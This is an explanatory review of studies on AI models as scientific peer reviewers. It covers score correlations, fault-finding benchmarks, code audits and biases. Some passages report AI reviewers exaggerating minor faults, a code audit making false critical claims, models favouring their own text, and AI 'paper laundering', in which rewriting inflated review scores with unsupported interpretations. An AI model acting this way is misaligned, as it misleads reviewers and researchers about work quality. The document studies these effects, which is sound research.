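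GPT-5's 0.62 is a correlation with the average of about four reviewers, while the 0.26 that Baumann and colleagues found for GPT-5.1 is a correlation with a single reviewer. If human reviewers correlate with each other at 0.18, a correlation of 0.26 with one of them corresponds to about 0.42 with the average of four. With samples of 50 and 60 papers, the remaining gap between 0.42 and 0.62 could be chance. By the same arithmetic, even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.68 with the average of four, or somewhat more if discussion had brought the reviewers' scores closer together. GPT-5 may therefore be near that limit, though with 50 papers its true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

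All three models scored these papers too high. The average score was 4.3 from humans, 6.8 from GPT-5, and 7.9 from the two open-weight models. Llama gave almost every paper an 8.

The designers of Stanford's free reviewer fitted its scores to ICLR 2025. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers from that conference. Its average score was about right, but it scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones on average, compared with a gap of 1.52 points in the human scores.

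A small gap in points is not a problem by itself, because a scale can be stretched. It matters how large the gap is compared with the spread of scores within each group. The last two columns of the table give the gaps in standard deviations, worked out from the averages and spreads in the two studies. (The spread of the ICLR 2025 human scores comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues' project page, *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*)

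| AI reviewer | Papers | Gap in AI scores, points | Gap in human scores, points | AI gap, standard deviations | Human gap, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's reviewer | 200, ICLR 2025 | 0.25 | 1.52 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50, ICLR 2026 | 0.87 | 1.53 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 50, ICLR 2026 | 0.09 | 1.53 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50, ICLR 2026 | −0.03 | 1.53 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

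Spreading out the scores from Stanford's reviewer would do little to help it distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones. A gap of 0.4 standard deviations means that a random accepted paper outscores a random rejected one about 60% of the time. Jiang and Ng reported 75% for the same service. The two tests used different papers and perhaps different versions of the service, but the lower figure comes from people who had no part in building the service. The gaps in human scores are inflated, as usual, because those scores helped decide which papers the conference accepted.

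The service's reviews don't include a recommendation to accept or reject, so Zhang and colleagues read its 200 reviews and judged which decision each one leaned towards. By their reading, 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones got a favourable review. That is a balanced accuracy of 64%, compared with the 66% that the AI Scientist's developers reported for their own reviewer on papers from the same year. The text and the score often didn't match. Some papers with scores above 6 got a negative review, and some around 4.5 got a positive one.

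Such a compressed score can make AI-written papers look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues had three coding agents (AI systems that can write and run programs) produce 117 computer science papers. Stanford's reviewer gave the 39 papers by Anthropic's Claude Code an average of 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 it would give an average ICLR submission. The reviewer's scores for accepted and rejected papers are only 0.25 points apart, so these similar averages are weak evidence that Claude Code writes papers as well as the typical human submitter. Its written reviews were favourable for only 41% of Claude Code's papers, compared with about 60% of ICLR submissions. Zhang and colleagues inspected the papers and the experiments behind them, and thought that none of the 117 was good enough for a leading conference.

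### Good reviews with useless scores

A detailed, sensible review may lead readers to trust an AI reviewer's score even when the score is a poor guide to acceptance. Fichtl and colleagues found that Qwen's scores for ICLR papers were almost unrelated to which papers the conference accepted. Yet when they asked GPT-5 to rate the reviews themselves on a seven-point scale, it gave Qwen's an average of 5.8 and the human ones 3.5. GPT-5 rated its own reviews highest, at 6.7, which is a good reason to distrust it as the judge.

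The researchers also compared the content of the reviews, which let them include 31 papers from *Nature Communications*, a journal whose published reviewer reports contain no scores. GPT-5.5 split each review into separate concerns, and the researchers counted how many of the weaknesses human reviewers named also appeared in the AI review. GPT-5 covered 52% of them at ICLR and 33% at the journal. A single human reviewer covered 27% of the weaknesses the other reviewers raised at ICLR and 14% at the journal. Much of GPT-5's lead came from raising more concerns, with a median of 36 per review compared with 11 for humans. When the researchers compared equal numbers of concerns, GPT-5 and the humans covered about the same share.

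GPT-5 raised 46% of the concerns classed as essential, 34% of those classed as recommended and 12% of the minor ones. That pattern is encouraging for its use as an assistant. But the journal publishes reports only for papers it has accepted, so this half of the study can't show whether an AI reviewer would tell a good submission from a bad one.

The same caution applies to AAAI's 2026 conference, the largest AI-reviewed venue since Agents4Science. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the AI reviews cost less than a dollar per paper. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But people can find a system's comments useful even if it would score papers poorly.

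### Sorting and ranking

The best results for AI scores come from newer models, tested in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026). The paper evaluates AIPR, a commercial manuscript-reviewing product that Georgantas founded and runs. To guard against bias, Georgantas published the hypotheses and analysis plan before comparing any scores with decisions. AIPR uses a model to rate a paper from 0 to 100 on five dimensions, then combines the ratings using fixed weights. With GPT-5.4, its scores on 100 ICLR 2026 papers had an AUC of 0.87 for predicting decisions and a rank correlation of 0.60 with the average human rating. The model's training data ended in August 2025, before ICLR released the decisions.

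Most of this ability came from the model. When Georgantas gave GPT-5.4 the same papers with a prompt of about fifty words, asking only for a score and a short reason, it reached an AUC of 0.80. The 0.07 difference from AIPR's AUC could be due to chance. AIPR's longer instructions made the scores more consistent. On ten papers, scores typically varied by 0.7 points between repeated runs, compared with 2.8 for the short prompt.

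AIPR also shows how much accuracy can depend on the threshold. Its scores cluster so tightly near the top of the scale that a threshold of 60 would have accepted almost every paper, giving a balanced accuracy of 51%. The short prompt had a lower AUC but reached a balanced accuracy of 72% at the same threshold.

Georgantas also ran AIPR with the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini on 300 papers: 150 rejected papers, 100 posters and 50 orals. Orals are the few accepted papers whose authors are invited to give a talk, and most other accepted papers are posters. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Georgantas reports for each score band.

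| AIPR score | Rejected | Posters | Orals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44–63 | 53 | 4 | 2 |
| 64–66 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| 67–69 | 25 | 22 | 9 |
| 70–71 | 17 | 23 | 9 |
| 72–81 | 15 | 41 | 28 |

The scores are good at identifying weak papers. The conference had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest score band. Georgantas estimates that this would rise to about 96% with ICLR's real mix of submissions, 73% of which are not accepted. Most of the weak papers that got high scores either contributed too little or had flaws that only rerunning an experiment or rechecking a proof would reveal.

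The scores are much less informative among the accepted papers. Based on the bands in the table, a random accepted paper outscores a random rejected one 81% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. A random oral outscores a random poster only 58% of the time, and the sample is small enough that the true figure could be 50%, the same as guessing. Georgantas does not claim that AIPR can rank strong papers.

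In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) found the same pattern with three leading models. They chose 100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2026, matched them by topic so that the models could not infer the decision from how fashionable a subject was, and removed any mention of the decision. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once.

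| Reviewer | Median score, rejected | Median score, posters | Median score, orals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Human average | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, though the groups overlapped. Gemini, for instance, gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. None of the models gave orals detectably higher scores than posters, while the human scores for the two groups differed clearly. The form allowed scores of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Human reviewers used all six, but no model gave a 0 or a 10.

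This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Each AI score is a single rating limited to even numbers, while the human score averages several reviews and can take values in between, which makes small differences easier to see. More importantly, the human scores helped decide which papers became orals. Papers chosen for their high scores include some that happened to get generous reviewers, and new human reviewers would probably rate them lower too. This may fully explain why GPT-5.4 and Claude scored orals lower than humans did. A fair test would need a second group of human reviewers whose scores didn't affect the decision, as in the NeurIPS experiments.

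Unlike range restriction, sampling unusually many excellent and terrible papers raises the correlation between AI and human scores, which can make an AI reviewer look too good. Orals were 1.6% of the ICLR 2026 submissions that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez collected, but they are a third of their sample and a sixth of the larger sample that Georgantas used. In a speedup study, the range of quality is likely to be narrow, because similar researchers working on similar problems would write both the AI-assisted and the unassisted papers.

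Detecting a drop in quality among accepted papers takes many more papers than detecting a drop from accepted to rejected. Suppose AI assistance lowered the quality of papers from the level of those ICLR accepts to the level of those it rejects. If AIPR with GPT-5.4-mini scored both groups with similar errors, about a dozen papers in each would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Stanford's reviewer would need about 115 in each. If quality fell only from the level of an oral to that of a poster, AIPR would need roughly 200 in each, assuming its 58% is not due to chance. Models released since early 2026, which none of these studies tested as reviewers, may do better. But that would be hard to prove, because human reviewers' scores for accepted papers have barely predicted which ones other researchers went on to cite.

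## Finding the faults in a paper

A single criticism of a paper is easier to test than an overall score. When one reviewer gives a paper a 6 and another gives it an 8, we usually can't show who is right. But if a reviewer writes that an experiment had no control group, anyone with the paper can look for one. They can also ask whether a control group would have mattered, and whether the reviewer backed up the complaint. Kim and colleagues used these three tests (correctness, significance and evidence) to compare AI reviewers with the human reviewers of the same papers.

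### Forty-five scientists check the criticisms

The study covers 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. Each had published human reviews and a public copy of the manuscript from before review, so the AI reviewers could read the same version as the human reviewers. Kim and colleagues split each human review into individual criticisms. They then had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. The models worked as agents that could open the supplementary files, read and run the paper's code, and search the web. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to support each one with quotations.

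Forty-five scientists from matching subfields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They first decided whether each criticism was correct and, if so, rated its significance as 2 (fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper), 1 (a typo or a point of style, for example) or 0 (better left out). If it scored at least 1, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, has a significance of 2 and has enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

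| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but more of their correct criticisms were important. In the last column, GPT-5.2 led the best human by about 12 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance, while Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly from the best human. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human's on 49% of papers and at least as good as the worst human's on 73%.

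The limit of five criticisms probably raised the percentage of the AI reviewers' criticisms that were useful, because they could leave out trivial points, while human reviews often include a list of typos. Kim and colleagues see the limit as a handicap for the AI reviewers, which is true if we count useful criticisms instead. By the study's totals, the best human made about 5 fully positive criticisms per paper and GPT-5.2 made about 2.4.

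The ratings are also noisy. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms, and they agreed on correctness 86% of the time, on evidence 88% and on significance only 60%. Because most criticisms were rated correct, two unrelated sets of ratings would have agreed on correctness about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.28 for correctness. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which was 0.82, because kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same.

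### Shared complaints and missed conventions

A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points in a human review, and a second human reviewer raised 26%. All three AI reviewers together raised 46%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, but the scientists rated 82% of these correct and 48% fully positive.

The AI reviewers repeated each other much more than the humans did. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper, and used a model to judge whether both made the same complaint about the same thing. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% of the pairs from two humans. Part of this gap arises because human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms and AI reviews 4.2, and longer reviews produce more pairs that can't match. Multiplying each rate by the average length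 of a review gives a fairer comparison. On average, an AI criticism had about 0.9 matches in another AI review, and a human criticism had about 0.3 in another human review. The difference is still threefold, so three AI reviewers provide much less than three independent opinions.

Of the scientists' 260 written comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews, 54 concerned ignorance of a field's conventions. GPT-5.2, for example, criticized a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but explained that the researchers keep them internally at CERN and nobody expects them in a paper. Another 46 were about harsh or excessive demands. In both cases, the reviewer had often identified something real but exaggerated its importance.

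In another 37 comments, the AI reviewer misread the paper and said that something was missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models. The paper had an equation for the correction and several lines explaining it. Kim and colleagues blame such errors on the amount of text an agent has to keep track of. When the manuscript, supplement, code and search results no longer fit in the model's context, the agent summarises them and loses details.

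The most common strength, cited in 45 of 132 comments, was rigour about statistics and methods. The AI reviewers noticed missing validation data, for instance, or tests that wrongly treated related measurements as independent. Another 28 comments praised them for reading the code. In a paper that used neural networks to model electrons, the main text and the algorithm gave different versions of the central formula. GPT-5.2 found that the code supported two versions, so readers couldn't tell which one the paper had used. The expert was impressed and admitted to rarely checking code because it takes so long.

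Repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model would be impractical, so Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, in which an AI judge applies the same tests to AI reviews of 78 papers. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that the judge rates fully positive. Recall is the share of the humans' fully positive criticisms that the AI reviewer also makes. With a limit of five criticisms, Claude Opus 4.5 was the best model, scoring an F1 of 50.9 out of 100. Kim and colleagues' own reviewing service, using GPT-5.4 and a limit of fifteen, had the highest F1 overall, at 58.6. Raising the limit from five to fifteen increased GPT-5.4's recall from 27% to 42% without reducing its precision.

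An F1 of 100 is unrealistic, because an AI reviewer would have to make every good point that any of the human reviewers made, and humans repeat only about a quarter of each other's points. The precision figures may also be too high. The AI judge accepted 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists in the original study accepted 60%. The gap was 22 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and only 3 for Gemini 3.0 Pro, so the judge's generosity seems to depend on which model wrote the review. In a calibration test, AI judges agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other, but a judge can do that and still be too generous.

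### Reviewing 22,977 papers in a day

The AAAI conference's AI reviewer, which covered every paper in the 2026 main track, also looked for faults without giving a score. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes how it worked. A program first converted each PDF to text that preserved equations and tables, because the model misread them when it had only the PDF. GPT-5 then examined the paper in five stages:

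- story: whether the problem is well defined and the evidence supports the main claim
- presentation: whether the paper is clear and well organised
- evaluations: whether the baselines, datasets, metrics and statistics are adequate
- correctness: whether the equations, proofs, algorithms and tables are right
- significance: how the work compares with earlier publications

Each stage built on the results of the earlier ones. GPT-5 could run Python code in the evaluations and correctness stages. In the significance stage, it could search the web but was instructed to ignore preprints, which would exclude a lot of recent AI safety research. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it.

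The reviews took less than 24 hours and cost under a dollar each, and OpenAI donated credits to cover the cost. Every paper also had at least two human reviews at that stage, and the AI reviews didn't replace any human reviewers. Each AI review was labeled as AI.

The organisers then surveyed authors and committee members. Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points they hadn't considered (by 0.61) and thoroughness (by 0.48). They also thought the AI reviews exaggerated minor issues more (by 0.38) and made more technical errors of their own (by 0.22). Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

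These answers show what people liked, not whether the criticisms were correct. Kim and colleagues had scientists check criticisms against the papers, but nobody did so here. Respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and 58% said they had expected AI reviews to be useful. The 2,009 responses would cover only 9% of the AI reviews even if each concerned a different one, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because a review without a score can't directly cause a paper to be rejected. Only 14% of the committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation, and 49% thought it had missed something that a human would probably have caught.

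The organisers checked the citations in 100 of the AI reviews. They found one error in 1,356 citations, which was the wrong venue for a real paper.

The organisers also built a benchmark to measure how well the system finds faults, called SPECS after the initials of the five stages. A model inserted 783 flaws into copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one flaw per copy. The system reviewed every copy, and a judge model decided whether each review had identified the inserted flaw. For comparison, the organisers generated reviews with a single prompt. The last column of the table comes from a sample of 35 flaws that two people inspected.

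| Type of flaw | Number inserted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system | Sampled flaws that both people thought a review should mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

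Splitting the work into stages clearly helped. The 64% is hard to interpret, though, because for more than a third of the sampled flaws, at least one of the two people thought a review needn't mention them. A good reviewer might notice such a flaw and leave it out. The correctness row is the most reliable, since nearly all of its sampled flaws were real errors. In the significance row, the significance stage alone caught 53% of the flaws, but only 45% made it into the final review. SPECS doesn't measure false alarms.

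### Errors with known answers

Real mistakes that authors have admitted make a more natural test. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a collection of 91 such mistakes from 83 papers in ten scientific fields. Each had led to a correction or a retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%, or about fifteen false alarms for each error it found. The precision figure may be slightly too low, because Son and colleagues counted any complaint outside their list as false, though their case studies suggested that models rarely found real errors that weren't on it. Models rarely found the same errors when they were run again. Over four runs, o3 found 38% of the errors at least once.

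Newer detection rates are much higher. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 of SPOT's errors. A single call found 16 of them (55.2%), while Google's tool found 26 (89.7%). The tool divides a paper into segments, uses more computation on the difficult ones and combines the results. In one paper, the single call accepted a false mathematical claim that the tool refuted by constructing a counterexample.

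These figures aren't comparable with o3's 21.1%. Jayaram and colleagues used only errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers, while nearly a third of SPOT's errors are duplicated figures. Equations were o3's best category in 2025, when it found 63% of those errors within four runs. The newer test also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. More importantly, Jayaram and colleagues don't report precision, so we can't tell how many false alarms came with the 26 errors.

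A survey asked authors about an earlier version of the tool, which they had used before submitting to two computer science conferences. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, 35% of the 733 respondents said the tool had found a substantial gap in their theory, but only 65% said its feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. At STOC, a theory conference, 56% of the 124 respondents said this about its feedback.

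Researchers can measure false alarms more directly by running a reviewer on papers without planted errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from typos and flipped signs to citations that reversed a paper's conclusion. They tested twelve reviewers on both the altered and the clean papers. Most had false-positive rates below 10% on the clean papers, though the researchers counted only definite allegations of error, not vaguer complaints.

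The choice of model mattered most, followed by the instructions. The table shows the share of inserted errors that each of three models found in the astrophysics papers, first with a one-sentence request for a referee report and then with 978 lines of instructions on what to check.

| Model | One-sentence prompt | 978-line prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
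| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

With the one-sentence prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of these errors, compared with 55% of the errors in Jayaram and colleagues' test. The two tests differed in both their errors and their prompts, since Jayaram and colleagues asked for a detailed list of errors. A referee report normally covers a paper's main problems, not every typo, so a low detection rate can mean that the model missed errors or that it left them out as too minor.

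Tools helped with errors that a model couldn't easily catch by reading alone. With the long prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, and 91% when it could also write and run code. Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewer, Skepthical, always retrieves the papers cited for key claims and checks them. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better.

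A reviewer that predicts decisions well may still be poor at finding errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several systems on 115 papers, each with one inserted logical error. The AI Scientist's reviewing method had matched a human committee's balanced accuracy with a different model. In this test it ran on a large open-weight model, and only 21% of its reviews mentioned the error. The best system, which *ProReviewer* introduces, mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews.

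Planted errors are probably easier to find than many natural ones, because they contradict the rest of the paper. For example, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) replaced a statement that the training and test data didn't overlap with one that they were the same. Another section still described the separate data, so an attentive reader could notice the conflict without knowing any machine learning. Authors who have really made this mistake usually describe their data consistently throughout the paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which used ten psychology papers, the models caught the first set of planted errors so easily that the test was useless, and making harder ones required deleting text as well as changing it.

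The psychology study also found that different models caught surprisingly different errors. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers repeat each other, but their reviewers could make only five criticisms each and probably all chose the most obvious ones. Combining models may add little to a short list of main concerns but help a lot in a search for hidden errors.

### Auditing the code

At Agents4Science, the conference for AI-written papers, Claude Code audited code that came with the submissions. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on one submission rates it "high" risk and lists warning signs, most with the relevant file and line number. The submission had a link to an anonymous website instead of experimental results, and it had no code for calculating the percentages in the paper. The report also suggests questions for the authors and lists files to request, which a reviewer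 with only the PDF would probably not have known to ask for.

The same audit falsely claims that the code relies on models that don't exist, including GPT-5 and o3, and rates this "critical", its highest severity. GPT-5 was in fact one of the conference's own reviewers. The audit dates from October 2025 but bases the claim on the models available in January. It also rates the lack of API keys (the passwords for using a model) as a "high" concern, even though it says that leaving them out is normal.

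Authors can correct mistakes like these if they have the chance to reply. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a system that gives them that chance. Its agents found missing code, programs that crashed, and differences between the code and the paper, and the authors responded with corrected code or explanations. According to the paper, repeated audits may reach different results, because an agent may look at different files or interpret the same evidence differently.

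Agents4Science also ran a simpler check that searched the web for every reference. Bianchi and colleagues report that only about 44% of the complete submissions had no suspicious references. A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is fake, but a person can find out in a minute or two.

### How much does each fault matter?

Suppose an AI reviewer finds six faults in one paper: two missing citations, an unclear figure, two undefined symbols and a small dataset. In another paper, it finds only that the model was trained on the test data. Counting faults would favour the second paper, even though its main result is invalid. A speedup study would therefore need to weight each fault. But subtracting the weights from a paper's score wouldn't work, because an unclear figure makes no further difference once another fault has invalidated the main result.

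The benchmarks don't provide such weights. SPECS counts an awkward presentation and a broken proof as one flaw each. SPOT has only two levels of severity, ranking errors that led to a retraction above those that led to a correction. Zubeldia and colleagues grade their errors as subtle, clear or blatant, but warn that the grades aren't comparable between types of error. The grades also don't measure severity, since a blatant error may be easy to fix and a subtle one can invalidate a proof.

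AI reviewers could assign the weights themselves, but they seem least reliable at judging importance. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study and the AAAI respondents both complained that AI reviewers exaggerated minor problems. James Zou, an organiser of Agents4Science, says in Stanford University's *Exploring AI’s growing role in scientific peer review* that AI is best at finding checkable inconsistencies, such as a number that differs between a table and the text, and weaker at judging novelty and significance. A model may also describe a serious fault and still give the paper a high score, as Stanford's free reviewer sometimes did.

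Human experts would therefore have to supply the weights, but they disagree too. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study agreed less about significance than about any other question, even though they only had to choose between three levels. Deciding how many points to deduct for a fault is harder, because it also depends on how much the rest of the paper is worth.

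## Preference for machine-written text

An AI reviewer that prefers machine-written text would bias comparisons between AI-assisted and unassisted papers, because it would raise the scores of only the AI-assisted ones. If a reviewer instead exaggerates minor faults in every paper, the error largely cancels out in the comparison.

Self-preference is a model's tendency to overrate text that it or a similar model wrote. Suppose a model gives its own paper a 7 and a human's paper a 6. If experts also think the model's paper is a point better, the gap is not bias. Even if experts think the papers are equally good, the extra point may come from style or length rather than authorship. Models tend to write fluent, confident prose, and the reviewer might give the human's paper a 7 too if someone rewrote it in that style.

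General leniency is distinct from a preference for machine-written text. Fichtl and colleagues found phrases such as "highly recommend" or "suitable for publication" in 47 of Llama's 50 reviews of ICLR papers, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. Those papers were ordinary conference submissions, so Llama was overpraising papers in general rather than favoring its own work.

To separate bias from quality, researchers need an independent judgement of each text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a model gives its own text and subtracts the score given by other models, which serve as "gold" judges. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) calls self-preference legitimate when the gold judges also prefer the model's text, and illegitimate when they prefer the competing text. If all models overrate machine-written prose, the gold judges do too, and neither method can distinguish that shared bias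 from quality.

### Why a model might favour its own text

One explanation is that models recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then pick the better of two summaries and identify which one they had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and 500 examples were enough to reach over 90% accuracy. Versions that recognised their own summaries more accurately also preferred them more strongly.

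Panickssery and colleagues also swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own label on one of two collections of articles. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either one. The researchers don't claim to have proved that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. The measurements were also unreliable, since GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices when the two summaries changed places, and Llama 2 reversed 89%.

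A simpler explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and perplexity measures how badly a text of *N* words fits those predictions:

*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wordᵢ | earlier words))*

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of feedback in education, cites earlier findings that AI judges give higher ratings to text with lower perplexity. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the words in a text. If it gives every word a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by choosing words with high probability. If these findings hold, a model can favour its own text without recognising it, and predictable human prose would benefit too. The study also found that the model and human raters disagreed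 about feedback written entirely by people. The human raters thought one teaching assistant's feedback was much better than another's, while the model rated the two about the same.

Models from different companies may also share preferences. Developers train them on similar text and reward similar kinds of answers, so one company's model might overrate papers, or critiques of arguments, written with another's. This would fit the finding that GPT's and Claude's assessments of papers are closer to each other than to people's. For a speedup study, shared preferences would be the hardest of these biases to avoid, because choosing a different AI reviewer wouldn't remove them.

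### A fairer test of self-preference

Many experiments count it as self-preference when a model chooses its own wrong answer over another model's right one. But a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from a third model:

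*self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)*

They reran four earlier studies this way, including the summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues. On one set of open-ended questions, the smallest Qwen2.5 model chose its own inferior answer 49.8% of the time, but it chose other models' inferior answers just as often, so it was apparently guessing rather than favoring its own. Gemma 2, a small Google model, chose its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, and 23 percentage points of that remained after the correction.

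On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no bias or a slight bias against itself. Roytburg and colleagues also found little evidence for the earlier claim that asking the judge to reason step by step reduces the bias.

These tests used short answers and mostly small or older models. They also compared one model's text with another's, so any preference the models share cancels out. The results weaken the case that models favour their own text, but they can't show whether models favour machine-written papers over human ones.

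### Confident wording

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of style by having Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half accepted and half rejected. It rewrote each paper once in confident language and once in hedged language, and was told not to change the scientific content. Six AI reviewers then scored the versions separately. Because the same model wrote both versions, self-preference can't easily explain a difference in their scores.

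| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Average score, confident | Average score, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 | 5.3 |

With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the hedged one for 21.0% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. Its average scores were close to that threshold, so a small change in scores could flip many decisions. The researchers also compared wording typical of native and non-native English writers and found that it made little difference.

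The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6, so the confident versions were much closer to the originals. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. The main effect therefore seems to be a penalty for heavy hedging.

The hedged and confident versions reported the same evidence, so a reviewer that rewards the confident wording encourages researchers to overclaim. This is especially harmful in safety research, where many conclusions deserve a hedge. A reviewer could still reasonably value "the method may reduce deception" less than "the method reduces deception", because it is a weaker claim. The hedged versions also scored lower on an automatic check of factual consistency with the original (0.895 out of 1, compared with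 0.965 for the confident ones), though removing the hedges recovered more than half of the difference.

Rewriting can also raise scores without making papers more confident. To test what they call "paper laundering", Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 ICLR papers, using each paper's source and an AI review of it. This cost about $0.25 per paper and raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. The rewritten papers contained more emphatic words such as "robust", but also more hedges such as "may".

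The gain came from more than style. The rewriting model had seen the reviewer's complaints, and some of its edits added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which fits self-preference, since GPT models did all the rewriting. But GPT reviewers might be easier to sway in general. A test with Claude as the rewriter could distinguish these explanations.

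### A simulated conference

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated the whole cycle of writing, reviewing and revising papers in *LLM-REval*. They took 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten topics and had DeepSeek models write a new paper based on each one's keywords. The system searched the literature, chose an idea, designed an experiment and wrote the paper. To save time and money, it predicted the experiment's results instead of running it.

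DeepSeek-R1 then played all the roles in a review process with three reviewers, author replies and an area chair. A paper's final score was the average of the area chair's score and the reviewers' scores from before and after the replies. Papers that scored at least 6 were accepted.

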